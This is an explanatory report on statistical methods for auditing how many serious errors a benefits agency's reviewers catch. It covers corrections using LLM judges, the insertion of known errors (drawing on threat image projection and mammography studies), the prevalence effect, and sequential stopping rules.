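*Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix, 2026) shows how a sample of human scores can correct automated ones, using 25,996 school essays that people had already scored. ChatGPT's scores were about 1.5 points too high on average. In one test, correcting them with the human scores of 7,798 randomly chosen essays gave an average of 2.85, compared with a true average of 2.86.

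### How much the correction saves

The saving depends on r, the correlation between the model's judgments and the experts'. r² is the share of the variation in the experts' judgments that the model's judgments account for.

If the experts' verdicts have variance σ², a random sample of n cases gives an estimate with variance σ²/n. With the best use of the model's judgments, only the variation they do not account for, (1 − r²)σ², still adds sampling error. A smaller sample of m cases is then equally precise if:

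(1 − r²)σ² / m = σ² / n, so m = (1 − r²)n

An r² of 0.3 therefore saves at most about 30% of the expert reviews, and an r² of 0.8 at most about 80%. The savings approach these limits only when the model judges far more cases than the experts do.

In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) calculates how many human reviews a study needs when the model judges fewer cases. If a study would need 200 human reviews without a model, a model with an r² of 0.7 lowers this to 65 by judging 2,000 cases. Judging more cases can't lower it below 60. With an r² of 0.1, extra model judgments make little difference. For a study that would otherwise need 100 human reviews, doubling the model judgments from 200 to 400 lowers the human reviews needed from 95 to 92.

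Kim's results come from formulas with assumed correlations, and none of the examples involves rare events. Kim also warns that a study will have too few human reviews if its pilot overestimates r². The agency could hardly estimate r² from a small pilot, because the pilot would probably contain no missed errors.

### Why the correlation is low for rare errors

When both errors and flags are rare, r² is roughly the share of errors that the model flags multiplied by the share of its flags that are right. The agency's model flags 50% of the missed errors, but only 3.1% of its flags are right, so r² is about 0.015. If experts sampled upheld decisions at random, the model would save at most about 450 of the 30,100 reviews the agency needs for those decisions.

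The same model would be much more useful if errors were common. In each row below, it finds half of the errors and wrongly flags about 1% of the sound decisions:

| Frequency of errors | Flags that are right | r² | Greatest saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 93% | 0.40 | 40% |
| 1 in 50 | 51% | 0.25 | 25% |
| 1 in 500 | 9% | 0.05 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,633 (the agency) | 3% | 0.015 | 1.5% |

In *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, Chen, Guo and Li (2026) found the same pattern in medical data. Comparing the numbers of two common types of pancreatic cell required 785 expert labels without a model and 306 with a good classifier, which had an r² of 0.98. Melanoma appeared in 1.8% of skin images, making it 29 times more common than the agency's missed errors. For melanoma, the best classifier reduced the labels needed only from 1,334 to 1,296. It would score an image with melanoma higher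 than one without 83% of the time, but its r² was below 0.05.

An agency might do better by making its model flag fewer cases. MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, uses language models to look for faults in its products' answers. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 24 of 4,002 flags were right. The team then had many of the models judge each case several times, kept a flag only if every run agreed, and rewrote the instructions so that borderline cases would pass. Afterwards, 43 of 88 flags were right.

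If the agency's model raised 100 flags and 49 were right, r² would be about 0.2 and the saving up to 20%. But stricter flagging may also overlook more errors. MagicSchool's models still caught all 570 severe failures that the team had created as tests, though the team had deliberately made them unambiguous. The missed errors at a benefits agency may be harder to spot, because a trained reviewer has already failed to notice them.

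#### Two mistakes in applying the correction

The agency should count each flag as a small fraction of an error. If it counted each as a whole error, the 1,900 wrong flags would make the differences between the experts' verdicts and the model's vary much more than the experts' verdicts alone, and the margin of error for the number of missed errors would be about four times as wide as with no model. Chen, Guo and Li use a tuned version of the method, which multiplies the model's judgments by a weight calculated from the data. For the agency, the best weight is about 0.03, close to the share of flags that are right.

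The second mistake is to train the model on the same expert verdicts that later correct it. The model will fit those cases unusually well, so its errors will look smaller than they are on other cases. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports simulations in which 95% intervals contained the true value only about 58% of the time when experts had labelled a tenth of the cases. *Cross-fitting* mostly solved the problem. It divides the labelled cases into groups and measures the model's errors on each group using a version trained on the others.

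### Why experts must still search the unflagged cases

Having experts check only the 1,960 flagged decisions would overstate the capture rate. This check would cost $784,000 and find 60 missed errors, so the agency would report a capture rate of 280 / 340, or 82%. That figure leaves out another 60 missed errors among the 194,040 unflagged decisions. Finding one of those would cost about $1.3 million in expert reviews on average.

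The flags are more useful for choosing which decisions to sample. If the agency puts flagged and unflagged decisions in separate strata and uses Neyman allocation, it can estimate the capture rate to within 10 percentage points with about 20,600 reviews instead of 32,900. This lowers the cost from $13 million to about $8.2 million. Experts would check 85% of the flagged decisions and 9% of the unflagged ones, but 16,800 of the 20,600 reviews would be of unflagged decisions.

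Mozer and colleagues also combined strata with a model's judgments, but their advice on sampling does not suit the agency. They tested the method on the 25,996 essays and on another 5,294 from an education trial. ChatGPT's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.67 and 0.61 (r² of 0.45 and 0.37). When people scored 30% of the essays, stratifying them mainly by ChatGPT's score reduced the variance by about a fifth compared with a simple random sample.

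Neyman allocation added little to this because every essay has a score and ChatGPT's errors varied by similar amounts in most strata. Mozer and colleagues therefore recommend sampling every stratum at the same rate by default. At the agency, however, the standard deviation of the experts' verdicts is about ten times as high among flagged decisions as among unflagged ones, so sampling both at the same rate would save only the original 1.5%.

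A model can also choose which case experts review next, learning from each verdict as it arrives. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) presents such a method, which keeps the estimate unbiased by giving every unchecked case some chance of selection. The paper includes a correction to its first variance formula, which sometimes made confidence intervals too narrow at small sample sizes.

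### Correcting for the model's error rates instead

The agency can also treat the model like an imperfect medical test. Experts label some cases to measure how often the model recognises errors and how often it raises false alarms, and the agency then uses the Rogan–Gladen formula to adjust the model's total. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a correction of this kind.

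Choi and colleagues compared this use of automated judgments with having people check a random sample directly. Eight language models judged one another's answers to exam questions, giving 56 pairs of judge and judged model. On text questions, only 6 pairs needed fewer human labels than direct checking, and on questions with images none did. The best pair reduced the number of labels by about 31%. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using its judgments would have required four times as many labels as direct checking. A judge that accepts most answers can be highly accurate when most answers are right, even if it rarely recognises a wrong one.

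Wrong answers were common in these tests. GPT-5.5, for example, got about 19% of the text questions wrong. The approach works far worse when errors are rare, because even a small uncertainty about the false-alarm rate amounts to more cases than there are real errors. By Choi and colleagues' formula, the agency's model would require about 66 times as many expert labels as direct checking.

Choi and colleagues also worked out, without an experiment, what happens if the people who check the answers make mistakes. Comparing the model with the checkers' labels measures how often it agrees with them, which may differ from how often it is right.

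### An audit that checked 103 documents out of 4,879

California requires prosecutors to make a first charging decision without seeing the race of the people involved. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) tested their own software, which uses the language model GPT-4.1 to remove this information from police reports. They used a newer model, GPT-5.5, to check 4,879 reports for anything the software had missed, and a person checked 103 of those reports: 78 of the 2,081 short ones and 25 of the 2,798 long ones.

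After the correction, the researchers estimated that among 1,067 of the long reports, 3.3% still contained information that the law requires prosecutors' offices to remove. Before redaction, the share was 98.2%.

A sample of 103 was very small even for leaks this common. At a rate of 3.3%, the 25 long reports would contain fewer than one leak on average. Each long report represented about 140 others. With a simple weighted correction, a single leak that GPT-5.5 overlooked in a long report would raise the estimate for all long reports by about 5 percentage points. The audit was good evidence that the software removed most of the information, but weaker evidence that the remaining share was 3.3% rather than, say, 8%.

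The agency could learn almost nothing from a sample that size, because its missed errors are 54 times rarer than the leaks. A random sample of 103 upheld decisions would have a 94% chance of containing no missed errors.

### When the model has the same blind spots

Walia and colleagues used human checks partly because GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 might overlook the same things. The agency's judging model could likewise overlook the same things as the original algorithm and the reviewers. For example, a missing doctor's letter could mislead all three.

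Using several models gives less protection against error than it seems to. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models which of two answers was better. Leading models from three different companies were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would if their mistakes were independent. By the researchers' measure, the three models provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges.

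*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) both found that better models make more similar mistakes. The second study found more similarity between models from the same developer, but Hossain and colleagues found about as much similarity between developers as within one. Choosing a judging model from a different developer may therefore not be enough to avoid shared mistakes. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, adding five weaker models to six leading ones roughly doubled the amount of independent information.

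The effect of a shared blind spot on the estimate depends on how the agency uses the model. Suppose the agency expects the model to flag 60 of the 120 missed errors, but it flags only 12, with the total number of flags unchanged at 1,960. If experts sample both flagged and unflagged decisions at random, the estimated capture rate will still average close to 70%, but the margin of error will grow from 10 points to about 13. If experts check only the flagged decisions, they will find 12 missed errors and the agency will report a capture rate of 280 / 292, or 96%.

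Random sampling cannot correct for errors that the experts also miss. If they read the same incomplete file as the model, they will often agree with it, which will make the model look more accurate than it is.

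## Inserting known errors into reviewers' work

An agency that inserts known errors doesn't have to search for the ones reviewers missed, because it already knows which cases are wrong. Every inserted error counts towards the capture rate, so 81 of them give a margin of error of 10 percentage points, the same as a random sample of 40,300 real cases. If it costs $400 to have an expert confirm that each inserted error is serious, confirming all 81 costs $32,400, plus the cost of writing the cases, compared with $16 million for the random sample.

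The 81 cases take up little of the reviewers' time. At ten minutes each, they take 13.5 hours in total, and each of the 20 reviewers sees about four. Adding them raises serious errors from 0.20% to 0.24% of the team's work.

Estimating each reviewer's catch rate to within 10 points takes far more errors. With natural errors alone, experts would have to check four years of every reviewer's decisions. With inserted errors, the agency could do it in one year, but it would need 81 for each reviewer, or 1,620 in all. Each reviewer would then see about 101 serious errors a year instead of 20, raising the share of their work that contains such errors from 0.2% to about 1%. Seeing errors more often may make reviewers more willing to report them, which would change the catch rate the test is meant to measure.

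The agency could compromise by inserting 20 errors per reviewer. The team's capture rate would then have a margin of error of 4.5 points, and the share of errors would rise to 0.4%, but each reviewer's rate would still have a margin of about 20 points.

### Threat image projection at airports

Airports already insert fake threats into screeners' work on a large scale. *Threat image projection* superimposes a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife, bomb or other prohibited item on the image of a passenger's real bag. The machine records a hit if the screener reports a threat within a set time and a miss otherwise, then shows the screener the result. If the screener reports a threat when no image has been projected, the machine records the alarm separately, since the screener may have made a mistake or found a real prohibited item.

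Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (2005) examined whether these scores could identify weak screeners. It compared the scores of 333 cabin-bag screeners on odd and even days. If the scores reflected lasting differences in ability, screeners who did well on odd days should also have done well on even days. The correlation was only 0.19 for one month of data and 0.33 for seven months. For 74 hold-baggage screeners, it was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six.

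The cabin screeners found nearly all the projected items, so their results differed little. The software also put a random item at a random position in whatever bag came next, so some screeners got harder images than others. The hold-baggage system used harder images of whole bags, with each item always in the same place. Hofer and Schwaninger advise pooling a large number of results before judging any screener, so that differences in luck and difficulty can even out.

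They also warn against using the hit rate alone, because a screener who reports more threats will tend to get more hits. Cabin screeners' rates of reporting threats when the machine had projected nothing ranged from 0% to 19%. The hold-baggage system could measure false alarms properly because half its projected bags were harmless.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million projections shown to 728 cabin baggage screeners over four years (*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, 2025). They measured *reliability*, the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them. A value of 0.7 is enough for a first indication, but they recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.7 took an average of 125 projections per screener, reaching 0.8 took 214 and reaching 0.9 took 481.

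The number of inserted errors needed per reviewer depends on how much reviewers' capture rates differ. If the rates at the benefits agency have a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, 81 inserted errors per reviewer would give a reliability of about 0.9. If they differ as little as the airport screeners' rates did in the first half-year, the same 81 errors would give a reliability of about 0.67.

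Reliability at the airport fell as the average hit rate approached 90%, because so many screeners had nearly perfect scores. They may have improved or learned to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when this happens. That makes sense for ranking staff, but removing easy errors from a test would lower the measured capture rate even if the reviewers had not changed. An agency should therefore keep a representative set of errors for estimating the capture rate, even if it uses a harder set to compare reviewers.

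#### Realism and performance on real items

Screeners can sometimes tell that an image is artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated a random sample of 600 projections from an airport. They judged that 24% contained visible artefacts, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and that 26% showed unrealistic scenarios, such as a gun lying openly in a tray. They found at least one of these problems in 34% of the images.

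An artefact can make an item easier to find, and screeners can learn to look for artefacts instead of weapons. The benefits agency would have the same problem if its invented claimants had no earlier correspondence or if their files all had the same creation date.

To see whether projection scores predict performance on real items, Buser and colleagues compared them with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found the items 79% of the time. Those with projection scores one standard deviation above average had nearly 50% higher odds of success, equivalent to a detection rate of about 85% instead of 79%. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues found a modest correlation in one set of data and none in another.

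The screeners found a larger share of projected items than of real ones. An airport therefore can't assume that a screener who finds 90% of projected items will find 90% of real weapons, even if the scores rank screeners correctly.

### The prevalence effect

Even a realistic test can overstate the share of errors reviewers catch if it makes errors too common. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes experiments that Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner published in 2005. Volunteers searched for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. They judged 2,000 images when 2% contained a tool, and a few hundred when 50% did. They missed a significantly larger share of the tools when tools were rare, but raised fewer false alarms.

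Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, report that making targets rarer can raise the miss rate from 10% to 30–40%. Across 62 comparisons from 29 publications, they found a large change in response bias but no consistent change in sensitivity. People who rarely see a target need more evidence before reporting one, but they remain about as good at telling targets from everything else.

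Response bias changed more when the difference in frequency was larger. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which may mean that studies with weak results went unpublished. The experiments were also visual searches, mostly with targets in 2% to 5% of images, so they are only a rough guide to how people read benefits files in which 0.2% of decisions are serious errors.

Signal detection theory gives an idea of what could happen at the agency. Suppose its reviewers keep the same sensitivity, a d′ of 2.6, and adjust fully to the new frequency of errors, as an ideal decision-maker would:

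| Inserted errors | Serious errors as a share of reviewers' work | Capture rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20% | 70% |
| 81 across the team | 0.24% | 72% |
| 81 for each reviewer | 1.0% | 87% |

Real reviewers may adjust much less. The agency can check this by comparing how often they overturn ordinary decisions before and during the study. With 81 inserted errors per reviewer, full adjustment would raise that rate from 2% to about 7%, an increase the agency could easily see in its records.

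The frequency of each kind of error may matter as well as the total frequency. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study in which people playing a game looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A kind of error that accounts for a tenth of the agency's total appears in 1 case in 5,000, or about twice a year for each reviewer. Inserting four more a year per reviewer would triple its frequency.

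#### A hospital that inserted cancers into ordinary screening

In the closest precedent for the agency's test, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Each inserted mammogram went to one radiologist, and each radiologist read about eight.

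The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. Nine months after the insertions ended, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where they knew they were taking part in an experiment and half the mammograms showed cancer. They missed 12%. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers that the radiologists had missed during ordinary work, so those 7 were clearly visible to people who expected more cancers.

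The laboratory differed from the clinic not only in the frequency of cancer but also in the stakes, because nobody's treatment depended on the laboratory answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made radiologists less careful in the laboratory than in the clinic. The result also matches other evidence that radiologists miss an estimated 20% to 30% of cancers in ordinary screening.

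The radiologists caught 35 of the 50 cancers, so the confidence interval for their capture rate is about 56% to 81%. At the hospital's usual cancer rate, finding 50 cancers by random sampling would have required about 16,700 mammograms and enough follow-up to identify the cancers that everyone missed.

### Enriched reader studies

Testing reviewers outside their ordinary work would be simpler. In an *enriched reader study*, people judge a set of cases assembled so that errors, or signs of disease, are much more common than usual. The agency could give each reviewer 81 serious errors and 81 sound decisions, which would take about 27 hours. No real claimant would be at risk, and all reviewers could judge the same cases. But half the decisions would be wrong, whereas serious errors are rare in the reviewers' ordinary work.

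Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, assembled 758 mammograms from a Swedish hospital, half of them from women who received a cancer diagnosis within two years. Two radiologists read each mammogram separately and discussed any that either had flagged. Six weeks later they repeated the process with an AI system that marked suspicious areas. The researchers compared the results with the decisions that other radiologists had made about the same women in ordinary screening:

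| Setting | Cancers detected (sensitivity) | Healthy women cleared (specificity) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary screening | 61% | 98% |
| Enriched set, without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Enriched set, with AI | 75% | 86% |

Nobody had told the radiologists how many of the mammograms showed cancer. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually realised that many did and became more willing to flag a mammogram.

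This is probably only part of the explanation. Ordinary screening had a d′, the signal detection measure of how well readers distinguish cancers from normal mammograms, of about 2.4. If the radiologists in the test had matched that d′ and only flagged more mammograms, they would have detected 81% of the cancers with a specificity of about 94%. Their actual specificity was 67%, which gives a d′ of about 1.3. They were different radiologists from those who did the original screening, and they had no earlier images or patient histories. A test that leaves out information available in ordinary work can therefore understate how well reviewers distinguish errors from correct results, even when it overstates the share of errors they catch.

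The AI's effect on the radiologists is relevant to the agency because the agency's reviewers also work with an algorithm's recommendation. The researchers used a threshold that an earlier study had chosen so that the AI would clear about the same share of healthy women as the average radiologist in ordinary screening. Alone, the AI detected 69% of the cancers and cleared 96% of the healthy women, and the radiologists' results moved towards its own. With the AI, they detected 16 cancers that they had previously missed, but missed 39 that they had previously detected. A test that hid the algorithm's recommendation from reviewers would not detect such effects.

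Some researchers tell participants about the unusual mix of cases. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, gave six radiologists 258 ultrasound examinations, half of them showing cancer, and told them the approximate proportions. The radiologists therefore didn't have to guess how common cancer was in the set. This design cannot show how they would behave if cancer were rare.

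Kwon and colleagues also caution against generalising measures that depend directly on how common the disease is. One such measure is the share of overturned decisions that are serious errors, which is 7% at the agency. It would be 97% if reviewers kept the same capture and false-alarm rates on a set that was half errors.

Enriched studies are better for comparing two versions of a tool on the same cases than for estimating a capture rate. Even then, a version that helps when errors are common may help less when they are rare.

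### Making the test resemble ordinary work

The agency can limit the prevalence effect by inserting errors slowly and spreading them across the team. It should also vary the kinds of error, because reviewers may learn to look for a kind that is used often.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) showed that this learning can be selective. Students searched arrays of letters for a T or an O, each of which appeared in 10% of ordinary trials. The researchers then mixed in extra trials that always contained one of the two letters. When every extra trial contained the same letter, students found that letter more often in the ordinary trials too, but became no better at finding the other.

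In another experiment, 80% of the extra trials contained one letter and 20% contained the other. Students' detection of the more frequent letter in ordinary trials rose from 70% to 79%. Detection improved even among students given no feedback, so making a target more common was enough to change their behaviour.

This side effect could help the agency. If it inserted many wrongful refusals of disabled claimants, reviewers might catch more real ones. But the measured capture rate would then describe how reviewers work during the test, and it could be much too high for other kinds of error. The agency also can't count on an overall improvement. In simulations of breast screening, Chen and Howe (2016, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*) found that inserted test cases changed people's response bias, but found no convincing evidence of better sensitivity than the usual practice of having two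 people read each image.

#### Copying real failures

The inserted errors should be based on real ones, including those found through appeals or earlier reference reviews. Staff who invent errors may make them too obvious or leave out the small inconsistencies of ordinary files. An expert can take a real file, replace the identifying details and restore the file to what the reviewer first saw, including the algorithm's wrong recommendation and any explanation that came with it.

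The agency should also insert sound cases prepared in the same way, as Evans and colleagues did. If reviewers overturn these much more often than ordinary sound decisions, something about the prepared files may be making reviewers suspicious. Without this comparison, the agency could mistake reviewers' ability to recognize test cases for an ability to catch errors.

#### Concealing and withdrawing the cases

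Evans and colleagues gave the inserted mammograms invented names, identification numbers and medical records, but kept each patient's true year of birth. No radiologist reported recognising an inserted case. The benefits agency would need to put matching entries in every database a reviewer might consult and assign the cases through the normal queue.

Reviewers can know that tests take place without knowing which cases are tests. The radiologists had consented to the study in writing, and airport screeners know that the machines monitor them. Knowing about a test may make people more careful, so the agency should keep inserting errors at a low rate for months instead of announcing a test week.

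The timing of feedback can also affect the result. Airport screeners learn immediately whether they have found a projected item, which helps with training. But Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial was associated with a larger prevalence effect, perhaps because nearly all of it confirms that there was nothing to find. Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the machine indicates that it contains no projected item. An agency that mainly wants a measurement should wait until the end of the study to tell reviewers how they did.

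The agency must still withdraw each inserted case before it affects anyone. At the hospital, the researchers kept inserted mammograms from receiving an official interpretation, and told a radiologist about the test only if the radiologist tried to enter a final abnormal report. The agency's software should stop an inserted case as soon as the reviewer decides it, before it can trigger a letter or payment. It should also keep these cases out of official statistics and the algorithm's training data.

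### Checking inserted errors against natural ones

A set of real failures can still give the wrong capture rate if it contains the wrong mix. Suppose 300 of the agency's 400 natural errors are visible in the file and reviewers catch 85% of them. The other 100 arise from missing documents, and reviewers catch only 25%. Together that makes 280 caught errors, or 70%. If reviewers catch inserted errors of each kind at the same rates, the result will depend on where the agency gets its examples:

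| Source of the inserted errors | Measured capture rate |
|---|---|
| Only errors visible in the file | 85% |
| Natural errors that reviewers caught | 80% |
| All natural errors, in their true proportions | 70% |
| Natural errors that reviewers missed | 48% |

Caught errors are the easiest to collect, since experts can find them among the overturned decisions. But they include too many of the kind that reviewers catch easily. The agency doesn't know the true proportion of each kind of error, because most errors from missing documents are hidden among the upheld decisions.

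It can estimate them by combining the test with its overturned decisions. If experts check all 4,000 of these, at a cost of $1.6 million, they will find 255 caught errors that were visible in the file and 25 that came from missing documents. The agency divides each number by the capture rate for inserted errors of the same kind:

255 / 0.85 + 25 / 0.25 = 300 + 100 = 400

The capture rate is then 280 / 400, or 70%, even though experts have not searched the upheld decisions at all.

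This estimate is less precise than the total of 81 inserted errors would suggest. If reviewers caught 10 of 40 inserted errors from missing documents, the interval for their capture rate on that kind of error would run from about 14% to 40%. The overall capture rate could then be from 59% to 77%, even if the agency knew the rate for visible errors exactly. The calculation also relies on inserted errors being as hard to catch as natural errors of the same kind. It leaves out any kind that reviewers never catch, because those errors do not appear among the overturned decisions.

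The agency can look for these gaps with a small random sample. Checking 5,000 decisions would cost $2 million and find about 10 natural errors. That is too few to confirm the capture rate, but the sample would be quite good at showing which kinds of error the test has left out. If a quarter of natural errors come from missing documents, there is a 94% chance that at least one of the 10 will be of that kind, provided that the experts look beyond the file.

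Some errors are difficult to insert even when the agency knows about them. A careful reviewer might discover a missing doctor's letter by calling the claimant, but an invented claimant cannot answer the phone. Airports have a similar limitation, since projected images test only how screeners read X-rays, while covert tests can also assess bag searches and pat-downs. The agency could have staff pose as claimants, but each case would take much more work.

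The capture rate from inserted errors applies only to the kinds of error that somebody thought of and could reproduce. If all 81 inserted errors are visible in the file, an agency may measure a capture rate of 85% quite precisely while its reviewers miss three-quarters of the errors caused by missing documents.

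## Stopping early when the answer is clear

If experts find that reviewers missed 15 of the first 20 serious errors, the agency hardly needs thousands more reference reviews to conclude that its capture rate is below 80%. In a *sequential* study, the agency uses the results so far to decide when to stop. This can roughly halve the average number of reviews, but only if the agency chooses its stopping rule in advance and accounts for it in the statistical analysis.

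### Why repeated looks give false assurance

The 95% in an ordinary confidence interval holds only if the agency calculates the interval once. If the agency recalculates it as results arrive, every new interval is another chance to be wrong:

| Equally spaced looks at the data | Chance that at least one interval leaves out the true value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
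| 20 | 25% |

Suppose the agency has to show that its capture rate exceeds 60%, and the true rate is exactly 60%. It calculates an interval after every 10 serious errors and stops as soon as the lower end is above 60%. It has roughly an 8% chance of wrongly declaring success by the 100th error, compared with about 2.5% if it looks only once, at the end. With no limit on the number of looks, it would eventually declare success. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) describes peeking at data to choose the sample size as a form of "p-hacking", or adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result.

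Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, simulated audits of the species labels on 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya. One of their methods recalculated a 95.5% interval for a biodiversity score every 25 reviews, without adjusting for the repeated calculations, and stopped when the interval was narrow enough. When records were sampled at random, the final interval contained the true score in 96 of 100 audits, but only 53 audits had the true score inside every interval calculated along the way. Stopping for precision did little harm here, but in the other 47 audits, an auditor free to stop at any point could have reported an interval that missed the true score.

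### Sampling until a fixed number of errors is found

The agency can safely keep sampling until it has found a fixed number of serious errors, because when it stops doesn't depend on how many of them reviewers caught. Haldane's *A Labour-saving Method of Sampling* (1945) proposed this approach, now called *inverse sampling*, for counting things whose frequency is unknown beforehand. It gives the example of a fixed sample of 1,000 blood corpuscles. If 20% are of the type of interest, the estimate is more precise than many purposes require, but if 1% are, it is too imprecise to distinguish 1% from 2%.

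The agency could sample cases until it finds 81 serious errors, which gives a margin of error of 10 percentage points at a capture rate of 70%, and then calculate the confidence interval in the usual way. This ensures that it finds enough errors, but it can't know the total cost in advance. If 1 case in 500 contains a serious error, the agency will need 40,500 cases on average, and usually between 32,000 and 50,000. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, it will need about 81,000 cases, at a cost of $32 million.

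The sample always ends on an error, so simply dividing errors by cases slightly overstates the serious-error rate. Haldane's estimate corrects for this:

serious-error rate = (m − 1) / (n − 1)

Here m is the number of errors and n the number of cases. If the 81st error is in case 38,000, the estimate is 80 / 37,999, or 1 in 475. The National Academies' *Data and Management Strategies for Recreational Fisheries with Annual Catch Limits* (2021) describes how to use the method to estimate a rare species' share of a catch. The standard error is about 49% of the estimate after finding 6 fish of that species, 24% after 20 and 10% after 100.

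The agency must count both caught and missed errors when deciding when to stop. If it stopped at the 24th missed error, the sample would always end on a miss, and the simple estimate of the capture rate would be too low on average.

### Wald's sequential test

An agency that wants to decide between two capture rates can stop much sooner. Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) introduced the *sequential probability ratio test*, which keeps a running score of how much better one hypothesis fits the data than the other.

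Suppose the agency wants to know whether its reviewers catch 80% of serious errors or only 60%, with a 5% chance of error on each side. Each serious error changes the score by the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities under the two hypotheses:

- If reviewers caught it, add ln(0.8 / 0.6) = 0.288.
- If they missed it, subtract 0.693, since ln(0.2 / 0.4) = −0.693.

The score starts at zero and does not change when a case has no serious error. The study stops when the score reaches ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94 in either direction. At +2.94 the agency concludes that reviewers catch 80% of serious errors, and at −2.94 that they catch 60%. Starting from zero, eleven caught errors in a row are enough for the first conclusion, and five missed errors in a row for the second.

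If the true rate is 80%, the score rises by an average of 0.8 × 0.288 − 0.2 × 0.693 = 0.0915 per error. The study ends near +2.94 in 95% of cases and near −2.94 in the other 5%, so the average final score is about 2.65. The study therefore needs an average of about 2.65 / 0.0915 = 29 errors. If the true rate is 60%, the same calculation gives 25. The actual averages are two or three errors higher because the last step usually carries the score past the boundary. A fixed-sample study with the same chances of a wrong conclusion needs 54 errors.

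At 1 error in 500 cases, Wald's test takes roughly 13,000 to 15,000 reference reviews instead of 27,000, and costs $5 million to $6 million instead of $10.8 million. Experts still have to examine about 499 other decisions for every serious error. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than Wald's under either hypothesis.

The savings shrink if the true capture rate lies between the two hypotheses. At the agency's true rate of 70%, the score barely drifts, so the study needs nearly 50 errors on average, and about a third of studies need more than 54. The two verdicts are also almost equally likely. The agency should therefore set a maximum sample size and allow for the result "not settled".

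Hypotheses that are closer together give a more useful answer but take far longer to test. To distinguish a catch rate of 70% from one of 65%, Wald's test needs about 470 errors on average, and the algorithm makes only 400 a year. A test with a fixed sample size would need 947.

Wald's test is much cheaper with inserted errors. The agency knows the result as soon as the reviewer decides the case, and confirming 25 to 29 errors costs about $10,000 to $12,000.

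### Group-sequential plans

Wald's test requires a decision after every error, which is awkward if experts work in large batches. A *group-sequential plan* schedules a few checks of the results and requires stronger evidence at some or all of them than a single check would.

For example, the agency might look after 27, 54 and 81 serious errors, and stop early if the capture rate clearly exceeds 60%. The table gives the number of caught errors it would need at each look. The second and third plans, named after the statisticians who proposed them, keep the total chance of passing reviewers who are only at 60% to about 2.5%:

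| Serious errors found | Ordinary interval, no allowance for repeated looks | Pocock plan | O'Brien–Fleming plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 22 | 23 | 26 |
| 54 | 40 | 41 | 42 |
| 81 | 58 | 59 | 58 |

The Pocock plan is equally strict at every look. If reviewers' true catch rate for serious errors is 80%, it has a 35% chance of ending at the first look and a more than 80% chance of ending by the second. The O'Brien–Fleming plan is very strict at first, with only a 2% chance of ending at the first look and about a 70% chance of ending by the second, but its last threshold is the same as in an ordinary study with 81 errors.

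The agency can also stop when the results are so poor that reviewers are unlikely to pass. This doesn't increase the risk of passing bad reviewers, though it slightly increases the risk of failing good ones.

### Confidence sequences

If the agency can't say in advance how often it will look at the results, it can use a *confidence sequence*. This is a series of intervals, one after each result, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The agency can therefore look at any time and stop for any reason.

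One way to construct the intervals is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against a particular capture rate, such as 60%. The gambler's money grows by a third whenever reviewers caught an error, and halves whenever they missed one. If the true rate is 60%, these bets are fair, because 0.6 × 4/3 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 1. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the gambler ever reaches $20 to 5%. If the gambler does reach $20, the agency rules out 60%. It does the same for every other possible rate, and the rates that remain form the interval. (The multipliers 4/3 and 1/2 are the ratios in Wald's test before taking logarithms.)

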